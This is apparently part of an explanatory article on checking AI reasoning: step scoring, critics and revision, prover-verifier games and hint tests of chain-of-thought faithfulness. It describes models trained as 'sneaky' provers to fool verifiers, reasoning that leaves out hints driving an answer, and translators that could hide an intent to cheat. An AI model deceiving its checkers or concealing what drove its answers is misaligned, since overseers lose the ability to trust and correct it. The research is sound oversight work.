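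The automatic labels also change what the reward model learns. In the fence example, almost every continuation of the mistaken first step would multiply 16 by £5 and reach £80, so the step would get a label near 1, although a person would mark it wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes step scorers that act as value models, which estimate the chance of success from a given point, from those that act as reward models, which score the step itself. A reader who sees only a number beside each step can't tell which kind of score it is.

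Du and colleagues used continuations to measure importance deliberately, and then tested whether anyone could judge it from the text. They call a step's importance its advantage and write it as:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the problem and all the steps so far, and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance of reaching the original final answer before that step is added, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance afterward. The researchers estimated each chance from 50 continuations. The advantage is about 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42 for the remark about point A in the geometry problem, and zero for the similar remark about the problem setup.

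Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate, so comparing just the points before and after a step could reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring points where the chance seemed to stay level. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

They applied this to three small Qwen3 models, with ten solutions to each of 180 mathematical problems. Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model, with its long-reasoning mode off, they made up about 1.8% of steps in the main test set. Many solutions to easy problems had none, because the model was already almost certain to reach its answer. The larger models did better mainly because they were likely to succeed from the first step, not because they recovered more often halfway through.

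### Why importance is hard to read off the page

The judges were four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole solution, and estimated the advantage of one step at a time. Du and colleagues scored the judges by how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. The best judge scored 0.065. Random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. The practical ceiling is about 0.6, because the labels are estimates and the results of one half of the continuations don't perfectly predict those of the other half.

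The team then trained the same four models as critics, using the measured results. The critics scored between 0.28 and 0.30 on wrong solutions, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on right ones. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in right solutions.

The measure doesn't show that critics are good at finding errors. In a wrong solution, a consequential step is usually one that moved the model towards its wrong answer, and often it was the line that stated that answer. A critic can easily recognise that line without understanding what went wrong earlier. Du and colleagues themselves suggest this as a partial explanation.

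They also measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the correct answer. For right solutions this is the same as the earlier measure, but for wrong ones it is closer to what someone looking for the error would want. On this measure, the critics no longer did better on wrong solutions, and relative to chance they did at least as well on right ones. On the main test set, the three weaker untrained judges were no better than chance, even though the prompt included the correct answer.

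### Validity and importance

A step's validity does not determine its advantage. The first step of the fence solution is invalid, but its advantage may have been zero, because a model that can solve the problem would probably have reached £80 anyway. Du and colleagues describe a valid step with zero advantage. In their example, a model evaluates a logical expression and would get it right from any point. A step that works out part of the expression is valid and the answer depends on it, but its advantage is zero because the model was already certain to succeed. A valid step can even have a negative advantage if it leads into algebra that the model usually gets wrong.

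A useful critique needs to address whether a step is valid. From "The area is not the length of the fence", a reviser learns what to change, whether or not the mistake affected this answer, and a reader learns not to reuse the method on a garden with sides of 6 metres. Checking validity requires knowledge of the subject, whereas measuring importance requires running the generator repeatedly. The judges' poor scores therefore don't show that people or models can't find errors by reading. Mittal and Arike's judges caught most planted errors when they knew which step to check. The results cast much more doubt on reading a trace to learn which thought produced the answer, and on treating a score learned from continuations as a verdict on whether a step is sound.

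Importance can still help decide where to look in a trace of a thousand steps, or which steps deserve credit in training. Long traces also raise a problem that didn't arise with the original labelling schemes. A reasoning model may make a mistake, detect it and start again, so multiplying the probabilities of all the steps would give a low score to a trace whose final argument is sound. The critique should identify an invalid step that the answer still relies on before anyone rewrites the solution. A reader can often do this from the text alone. In the fence solution, for example, the mistaken 16 in the first line is used again in the second.

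## From a detected error to a corrected answer

Early research on model-written critiques mostly measured how many mistakes they helped people find. Newer experiments also test whether the answers are then corrected, and they show that revision often fails even when detection is good.

### Critics that read only the output

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. The critic read the question, the passage and the finished summary. People who saw up to eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People with the critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

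The team also had models rewrite their own summaries. Large models improved theirs, while small ones gained little or nothing. A large model did better when it revised from its own critique than when it was simply asked for a better version, but only if it first wrote several critiques and chose the most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best did about as well with a similar amount of computing. Writing several revisions without any critique and keeping the best seemed to do better still, so critiques may not have been the best use of the computing.

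Saunders and colleagues suspected that models could recognise flaws they couldn't state. To test this, they had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The estimates also worked better than the critiques on logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the estimates' advantage may come from clues such as writing style, rather than from specific flaws the model recognised but couldn't state.

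Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It read the user's request and the largest block of code in ChatGPT's reply. The team discarded the rest of the reply, including any explanation. Like the earlier experiment, this one tested critiques of an output, so it can't show whether exposing the reasoning helps.

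CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. The team estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs, so training a model to criticise took much less computing than making it larger would.

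The experiment measured only error detection. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would be to train code-writing models on human feedback given with and without CriticGPT's help, then compare the models' code. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They also found that critics catching more real bugs reported more imaginary ones, and did not know which balance would be best for training.

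### What revision gains and loses

That balance depends on what happens to each flagged answer:

new accuracy = old accuracy + (wrong answers flagged × fix rate) − (right answers flagged × spoiling rate)

Flagged answers are counted as shares of all answers. The fix rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that the reviser corrects, and the spoiling rate is the share of flagged right answers that the reviser makes wrong.

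Tu and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, supply the flagged shares.

| Per 100 answers | Answer only | Answer plus reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 76.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 | +16.2 |
| Right answers flagged, of 23.2 | 2.2 | 10.2 | +8.0 |

Nobody revised these answers, so the fix and spoiling rates here are assumed. If each rate is the same whether or not Claude sees the reasoning, showing the reasoning changes the final accuracy by 16.2 × the fix rate − 8.0 × the spoiling rate. Accuracy rises only if the fix rate is more than about half the spoiling rate. The next table gives the accuracy after revision for three pairs of assumed rates, from a starting accuracy of 23.2%. Its last column is for a reviser who reworks every answer without using a judge.

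| Assumed fix rate | Assumed spoiling rate | Claude sees answer only | Claude also sees reasoning | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 39.2% | 42.5% | 41.6% |
| 30% | 60% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 27.6% | 25.2% | 19.3% |

Under the most favourable assumptions, the reasoning adds about three points, and the whole judging step adds less than one point compared with revising every answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the same questions correctly without any checking. To match that accuracy with a 20% spoiling rate, the reviser would have to fix about 36% of the wrong answers that Claude flagged after reading the reasoning.

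The example also makes revision look better because so many of the answers were wrong. If half had been right and Claude had made errors at the same rates, seeing the reasoning would have led it to flag 10.5 more wrong answers and 17.2 more right ones for every 100 answers. For these extra flags to improve the results, the fix rate would have to be more than 1.6 times the spoiling rate, or almost 15 times if 90% of the answers had been right.

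Reasoning might also raise the fix rate, an effect this calculation leaves out, because a critique that identifies the false line gives the reviser something specific to change. On factual questions, though, the reviser still has to know the right fact or be able to look it up.

### Errors that a model registers but doesn't repair

A model might be able to repair its own mistakes if it had some internal record of them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a record in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The researchers built a probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers to predict whether a trace ends in a wrong answer. They trained it on data from 100 competition mathematics problems and tested it mainly on 200 others.

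They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the activations at the end of the trace scored 0.95. The model's stated confidence scored only 0.67, since it averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

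A classifier that used only the text of the first reasoning step scored 0.59. The fair comparison is with a probe of the model's activations restricted to the same step, which scored 0.79. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models conceal their errors and that auditing the written reasoning is unreliable. But their text classifier used word frequencies and couldn't check calculations, so it couldn't have detected the error in the theatre example, where 148 + 267 was given as 405. A judge who reads the steps might find errors that this classifier missed.

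The team then tried to use the signal to correct errors in four ways, with these results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Attempt | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the activations away from the direction that signals error | 53% | 47% to 56% |
| Write 12 traces and keep the one with the lowest error score | 75% (majority vote) | 62% |
| Have the model try again and let the probe choose between answers | 60% | 60% |
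| Replace or blend activations with those from a correct trace | 65% | 0% to 52% |

The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better in some cases, gaining up to four points from shifted activations. In the last experiment, subtracting the error signal raised its accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a sample of just 15 problems, so the gain amounts to two more problems solved.

The team also ran the retries with perfect detection, using the answer key to retry only the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose by one point, whereas it fell by three when the model retried every answer. These figures imply that the model fixed about 2.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 7% of its right ones, though both rates are rough because the accuracies are rounded. With so few successful repairs, even a perfect detector is of little use. However, the model was only asked to try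 again, and telling it where the mistake was might have helped more.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, report much better self-correction. They planted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's chain of thought and let it continue. On GSM8K problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake in their written reasoning less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the model gave the right final answer. The researchers call this hidden self-correction. A judge checking the reasoning could therefore find a real error, follow it to the wrong conclusion, and reject a correct answer.

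To strengthen this behaviour, Phan and colleagues compared each model's activations in runs where it had silently recovered with its activations in runs that had no planted mistake. They call the average difference the model's critique vector. Adding Qwen3-4B's vector to its activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

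The two studies used different kinds of mistakes. Qwen3-4B normally solves about 96% of the GSM8K problems, so it was usually capable of correcting a planted mistake. Yuan and colleagues' models had made their own mistakes, often on problems they couldn't solve reliably. When Phan and colleagues' models made their own mistakes, they too rarely recovered, reaching the right answer in at most 11% of cases.

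The two directions in the activations also represent different things. Yuan and colleagues' direction separates wrong traces from right ones, while the critique vector distinguishes between runs that recovered from an error and runs that had none. A direction that detects failing reasoning may therefore not help correct it.

Steering makes much less difference on ordinary problems. Phan and colleagues tested each of four models with its own critique vector on four unaltered mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose in seven of the 16 combinations, stayed the same in seven and fell in two. The largest gain, from 46.7% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to two problems out of 30. Steering can evidently help a model recover from a simple mistake that someone else inserted, but there is little evidence yet that it corrects many of the model's own mistakes.

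### Critics that intervene while an agent works

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. A critic can intervene before a mistake affects later steps, but it can also interrupt an agent that is about to succeed.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a 0.6-billion-parameter critic to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, the accuracy of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% without these interventions to 38.5% at best with them. Two other agents gained nothing or lost a few points.

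The researchers use nearly the same accounting as above, but combine detection and revision. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. In a trial on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of tasks by itself. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, for an expected gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The largest gain in the full experiment was 2.8 points. At these rates, the critic would lower the success rate if the agent failed fewer than about 82% of tasks by itself.

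Even perfect detection would have corrected few of the failures. When Vasudev and colleagues counted only interventions on HotpotQA tasks that the agents would otherwise have failed, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points, which means the agents recovered in only 11% to 18% of those tasks. Running each task twice and keeping the better attempt would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. Both estimates assume perfect judgment, but choosing between finished attempts can't derail either of them.

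The standard warning did not explain what was wrong. When the team replaced it with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%, so a more detailed critique can make an agent's response worse.

### Training a critic on what its advice achieves

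Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, got much larger gains by training the critic on the effects of its advice. Their method, Caddie, stops an agent partway through a task and has the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues the task separately with each piece, and training makes the critic more likely to give advice that led to success. Training changes only the critic. Afterward, the agent decides when to ask for help, up to three times per task.

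The table shows success rates on MuSiQue, whose questions require the agent to combine facts. Here, the agent draws those facts from 20 supplied passages. The trained critic is a version of the small model Qwen3-4B.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Kimi K3 critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
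| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3, a much larger model, did worse with advice from another copy of itself than with none, but better with advice from the small trained critic. A critic's general ability did not reliably predict whether its advice would help. The gains were smaller when agents had to search Wikipedia, ranging from 0.8 to 6.2 points for agents the critic had not trained with.

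These results are strong evidence that critiques can improve outcomes, but weaker evidence that finding errors does. The critic read the task, the agent's actions and their results, and Polezhaev and colleagues did not test it with less information. On a separate web-search benchmark, much of its advice was to look for more evidence or to stop and answer. The researchers warn that on self-contained problems, such as mathematics, a critic trained this way may learn to solve the problem and have the agent copy its solution. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) addresses a similar concern in programming by training a critic to advise on strategy while the agent writes the code.

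Agents working in parallel can also expose one another's mistakes. In *ExComm* (2026), a separate module compares four agents' beliefs after each step, uses tools to settle contradictions, and sends corrections to the agents involved. Between 67% and 72% of the agents' errors contradicted another agent's beliefs. On competition mathematics and GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, the full system beat the best alternative by an average of 5.7 points with one model and 5.0 with another.

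Corrections account for only part of this gain. In mathematics, they raised accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4%, provided that the system added them to an agent's beliefs without deleting the old ones. On the hardest GAIA tasks, they raised accuracy only from 9.0% to 9.3%. Accuracy on those tasks reached 14.8% when a second module also steered the agents towards different approaches.

Any such result is less convincing if the critic has seen the right answer, because the critic can then pass on information that would not be available in real use. Neither Caddie's critic nor the correcting module in *ExComm* received reference solutions. *ExComm* gave those only to separate models that measured how often agents recovered from errors. By contrast, the critic in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which helps to train agents, reads the official final score of each attempt. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026),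 which also uses critiques for training, includes a version of its reviewer that does not see the reference answer, the scoring criteria or the database state. A reviewer that sees such information may be useful in training, but its success is weak evidence of how well critics perform when they see only the agent's work.

Polezhaev and colleagues also compared training a critic with training the agent. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 49.7% after training on the task, compared with 46.9% when it was untrained but used the trained critic. Training a new critic for the improved agent raised its success rate to 63.6%. Critiques can therefore improve results further even after the agent has been trained, although running the critic requires more computation for each task.

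## Prover-verifier games: training a solver to be checkable

A critic can judge only what the generator writes, so another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that are easier to check. Ordinary post-training doesn't reliably do this. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it made right answers easier to accept but not mistakes easier to catch. A prover-verifier game trains for checkability directly. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, learns to judge them while the prover is trained to fool it.

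*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

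The verifier's method is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the correct answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no". Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending nothing useful. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly those in which its method is complete and sound. In their experiments, verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

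### One round of the game

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to written solutions. The OpenAI team used two models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. The problems came from GSM8K and from a set of about 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had written. The prover trained on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other.

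Each round starts with the verifier. It learns to give every solution *z* to a problem *x* a score, *V*(*x*, *z*), by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Training raises the probability that the right one ranks higher:

P(right ranks above wrong) = σ(*V*(*x*, right) − *V*(*x*, wrong))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1.4 points gives about 0.8. In the first round, the wrong solutions are the prover's ordinary mistakes.

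The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains. For each problem, a prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. It writes a batch of solutions, and *V*′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is:

*R* = *c* × *h* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

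Here *c* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *h* is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, includes a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The table uses invented scores to show how four solutions would fare in either role.

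| Solution | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, answer 45 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Clear working except for 5 × 9 = 36, answer 36 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Muddled working, answer 45 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Irrelevant remarks, answer 12 | −1.8 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the solver earns less for the muddled right answer than for the fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave persuasion priority over correctness. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a tiny model could tell them apart. They suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

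Convincing mistakes such as 5 × 9 = 36 go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models start again from their original state, so only the data changes. The new verifier learns to give the old trick a low score, so the prover must be trained to produce a different one. In OpenAI's example from round 3, the sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a verifier can catch the mistake only by comparing the first one with the problem.

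The sneaky prover needed more training each round before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The team also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers. After the first round, no attacker managed to exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but some attacks still worked against verifiers with a thousandth until round 4.

### What happened to human checkers

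For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for correctness alone. It began to write longer solutions that solved each problem in several ways. Later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still often right.

The team then collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people on solutions from different stages of training, with similar numbers of right and wrong solutions. People had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also took longer to reach a correct verdict.

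People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the game progressed. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions from the original model, which had learned partly from human-written mathematics. The game therefore kept solutions legible as the prover's accuracy rose, but it didn't make them easier to check than they were at the start.

The time limit probably exaggerated the damage from training for correctness alone, because 45 seconds is too short to read a long solution properly. The choice of problems may also have exaggerated it. The team left out problems that a prover had got right or wrong in all 128 attempts, and the problems that remained for a more accurate prover may be harder to judge. People had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but a program labelled solutions by their final answers, so someone who rejected a right answer because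 of a faulty step may have been counted as mistaken.

Every participant saw a full solution, so the experiment compares kinds of reasoning and can't measure how much any of them helped. Many adults could solve a grade-school problem in 45 seconds without seeing a solution.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is a kind of performance tax, which Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) defines as the performance a model loses when developers align it, compared with an unaligned version. OpenAI reported that training with the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would mean that the original model started at around 40%.

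The game roughly halved the checkers' error rate compared with training for correctness, but it doubled the number of wrong answers they had to catch. Suppose checkers misjudge 15% of solutions from the game and 30% of those from the prover trained for correctness, whether the answers are right or wrong.

| Of 100 answers | Trained for correctness alone | Trained in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 51 |
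| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 14 | 34 |

On these assumptions, both provers get the same number of wrong answers accepted, and the less legible one supplies slightly more right answers. The game's advantage is that 79% of its prover's rejected answers are wrong, compared with 37% of the other's, so a reviser would waste less effort. But the reviser would have to be very good at fixing mistakes to put the game's prover ahead. One who fixed 80% of the rejected wrong answers and spoiled 30% of the rejected right ones would only just make up the difference.

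Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the tax. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it, which may have limited its accuracy. They also used a single model, with different prompts, as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, which may be why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. The experiments date from 2024 and used easy problems. Small models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the 20-point gap can't be used to estimate the tax on a current model.

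Later reasoning models provide some evidence that unreadable text can help a model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning but still gave coherent final responses. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts contributed to the answers, though the cut would also have removed any readable reasoning that came later. Claude models wrote more legibly, so not all capable models reason this way.

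### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its reasoning into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built such a system with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions for a small verifier, Qwen2-1.5B. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it was given the right answer and had to write a convincing argument for a different one.

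Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the steps leading to that answer can be completely different from the solver's. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems similar to those in GSM8K.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
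| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but this was nearly guaranteed because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost in an ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and that this may have been a main cause of its low accuracy.

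They had no human checkers and judged legibility by looking at samples. In one discouraging sample, the task was to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition, and wrote 168. The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers but answered 126. The translation was shorter than the solver's solution but harder to check, because the two translators' texts are almost identical until the last line and a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right.

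The translator's reward also does little to discourage it from defending the solver's mistakes. A translation that keeps the solver's answer gets −2 if its verifier score is no higher than the average for its batch. If its score is above average, the reward is +*V*′ when the solver was right and −*V*′ when the solver was wrong. Kim and Lee scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 in batches of four, so *V*′ can't exceed about 1.7. A convincing translation of a wrong answer is therefore always penalized less than an unconvincing one, which gets −2. The verifier has to learn not to give these convincing translations high scores, as it does with those of the sneaky translator.

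As with any unfaithful reasoning, the separation matters less to someone checking the answer than to someone who wants to know how the solver works. Suppose a translator were given the earlier solution, which used a garden's area as the length of its fence. The translator could calculate the perimeter properly and still end with £80. The reader would correctly accept the answer, but wouldn't learn that the solver confuses area with length and will probably get the next garden wrong. A translator could also remove a line that revealed an intention to cheat.

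There is still a good argument for separating the translator from the solver. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to be legible may teach a model to hide its intentions. If developers train only the translator this way, they avoid putting that pressure on the solver's reasoning and can keep it for monitoring. But users who see only the translation have to rely on someone else to read the original.

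### From a small verifier to people

The method's most important claim is that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The main human experiment supports this for the helpful prover's solutions to grade-school problems. The claim that sneaky solutions which are better at fooling the verifier are also better at fooling people rests on a pilot study with only ten people. Over a month, they saw solutions in order from the earliest rounds to the latest, and they became less accurate. The solutions may have become subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers may also have become tired or bored.

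A more robust verifier doesn't necessarily mean more legible solutions. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and earned its reward purely by convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds, but people judged the solutions no more accurately. (This result comes from the same flawed pilot.)

The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father was largely repeated filler ending with "385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing, though the team couldn't rule out that better training settings would have widened this range. A developer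 who can't predict the right size would still have to test the results on people.

Some evidence suggests that traces legible to one small model tend to be legible to another. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 generators by how much their traces helped each of two small models, and the two rankings correlated at about 0.90. They did not test whether people would rank the generators similarly.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that training a sneaky prover teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people. Kirchner and colleagues think the sneaky prover is also useful, because its subtly wrong solutions are good material for training critics.

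### Harder subjects and missing answers

Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested only on grade-school mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day tried several versions of the game on a harder task, deciding whether a Python program met its description. For each problem they took two working solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Every version did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The best, which let the verifier question the prover over several turns, improved accuracy by about 11%. However, a change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the original advantage came from the lone verifier's poor training.

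Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest where a small verifier might stop being useful, although they measured existing traces and didn't train anything for legibility. On law school logic questions, a small judge raised fewer false alarms about traces that were more helpful to small models (helpfulness had a correlation of 0.82 with the share of the judge's alarms that were justified). It did not catch more errors, and the benefit did not appear in graduate-level science. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has a verifier question a prover over many rounds, describes the same limit. Its strong results on graduate-level science came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover. Near the limit of its knowledge, a verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones.

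The mathematical guarantees don't remove this limit. Kirchner and colleagues' proof assumes that the prover can represent any possible rule for answering problems, which no real model can. Training may also never reach the ideal outcome. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the guarantee for the original one-message game fails when its assumptions are relaxed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may misjudge a check even when the procedure spells it out, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question well.

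The game also requires known correct answers during training, both to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. In subjects without such answers, developers would have to hope that a prover trained on other subjects still writes checkable solutions. The method also requires subjects in which people can explain their reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as a counterexample, because people recognise faces easily but struggle to explain how.

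Even with an answer key, the game has the same weakness as outcome supervision, because it would reward the helpful prover for writing the fence solution convincingly.

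## Hint tests: does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A solution can be easy to check and still leave out why the model gave its answer. Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so researchers supply one in a hint test. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

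### The test in numbers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random as the target. One hint attributed the target to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A third presented the target as the entry in the answer key, a fourth as the answer an automated grader expected, and a fifth as an answer obtained by breaking into the answer database. A sixth hint moved the target to position A, but it changed few answers, and Young leaves it out of the main count.

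Suppose the right answer is B and the hint points to C. A model that answers B without the hint and C with it counts as influenced. If it answers B both times, the hint had no visible effect, so there was nothing to disclose in the reasoning.

| Outcome, all 12 models together | Count |
|---|---|
| Questions asked with one of the five text hints | 29,880 |
| Model switched to the hinted answer | 10,276 |
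| Reasoning acknowledged the hint | 7,161 |
| Reasoning did not acknowledge it | 3,115 |

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches that the reasoning acknowledges, here 7,161 of 10,276, or 69.7%. The 3,115 unacknowledged switches are 30% of all switches but only about 10% of the hinted questions. A model that seldom follows hints can therefore have a low faithfulness rate and still mislead few people.

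The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models, which gave a rate of 82.6%. The two methods differed most on the professor hint, where Claude's rate was 53.9% and the second method's was 97.3%. Nearly every model named the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not judge that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. The looser count is arguably better for a reader who only needs a warning, since any mention of the professor is a reason to check the answer, but the stricter count matters more to someone who wants to know why the model chose that answer.

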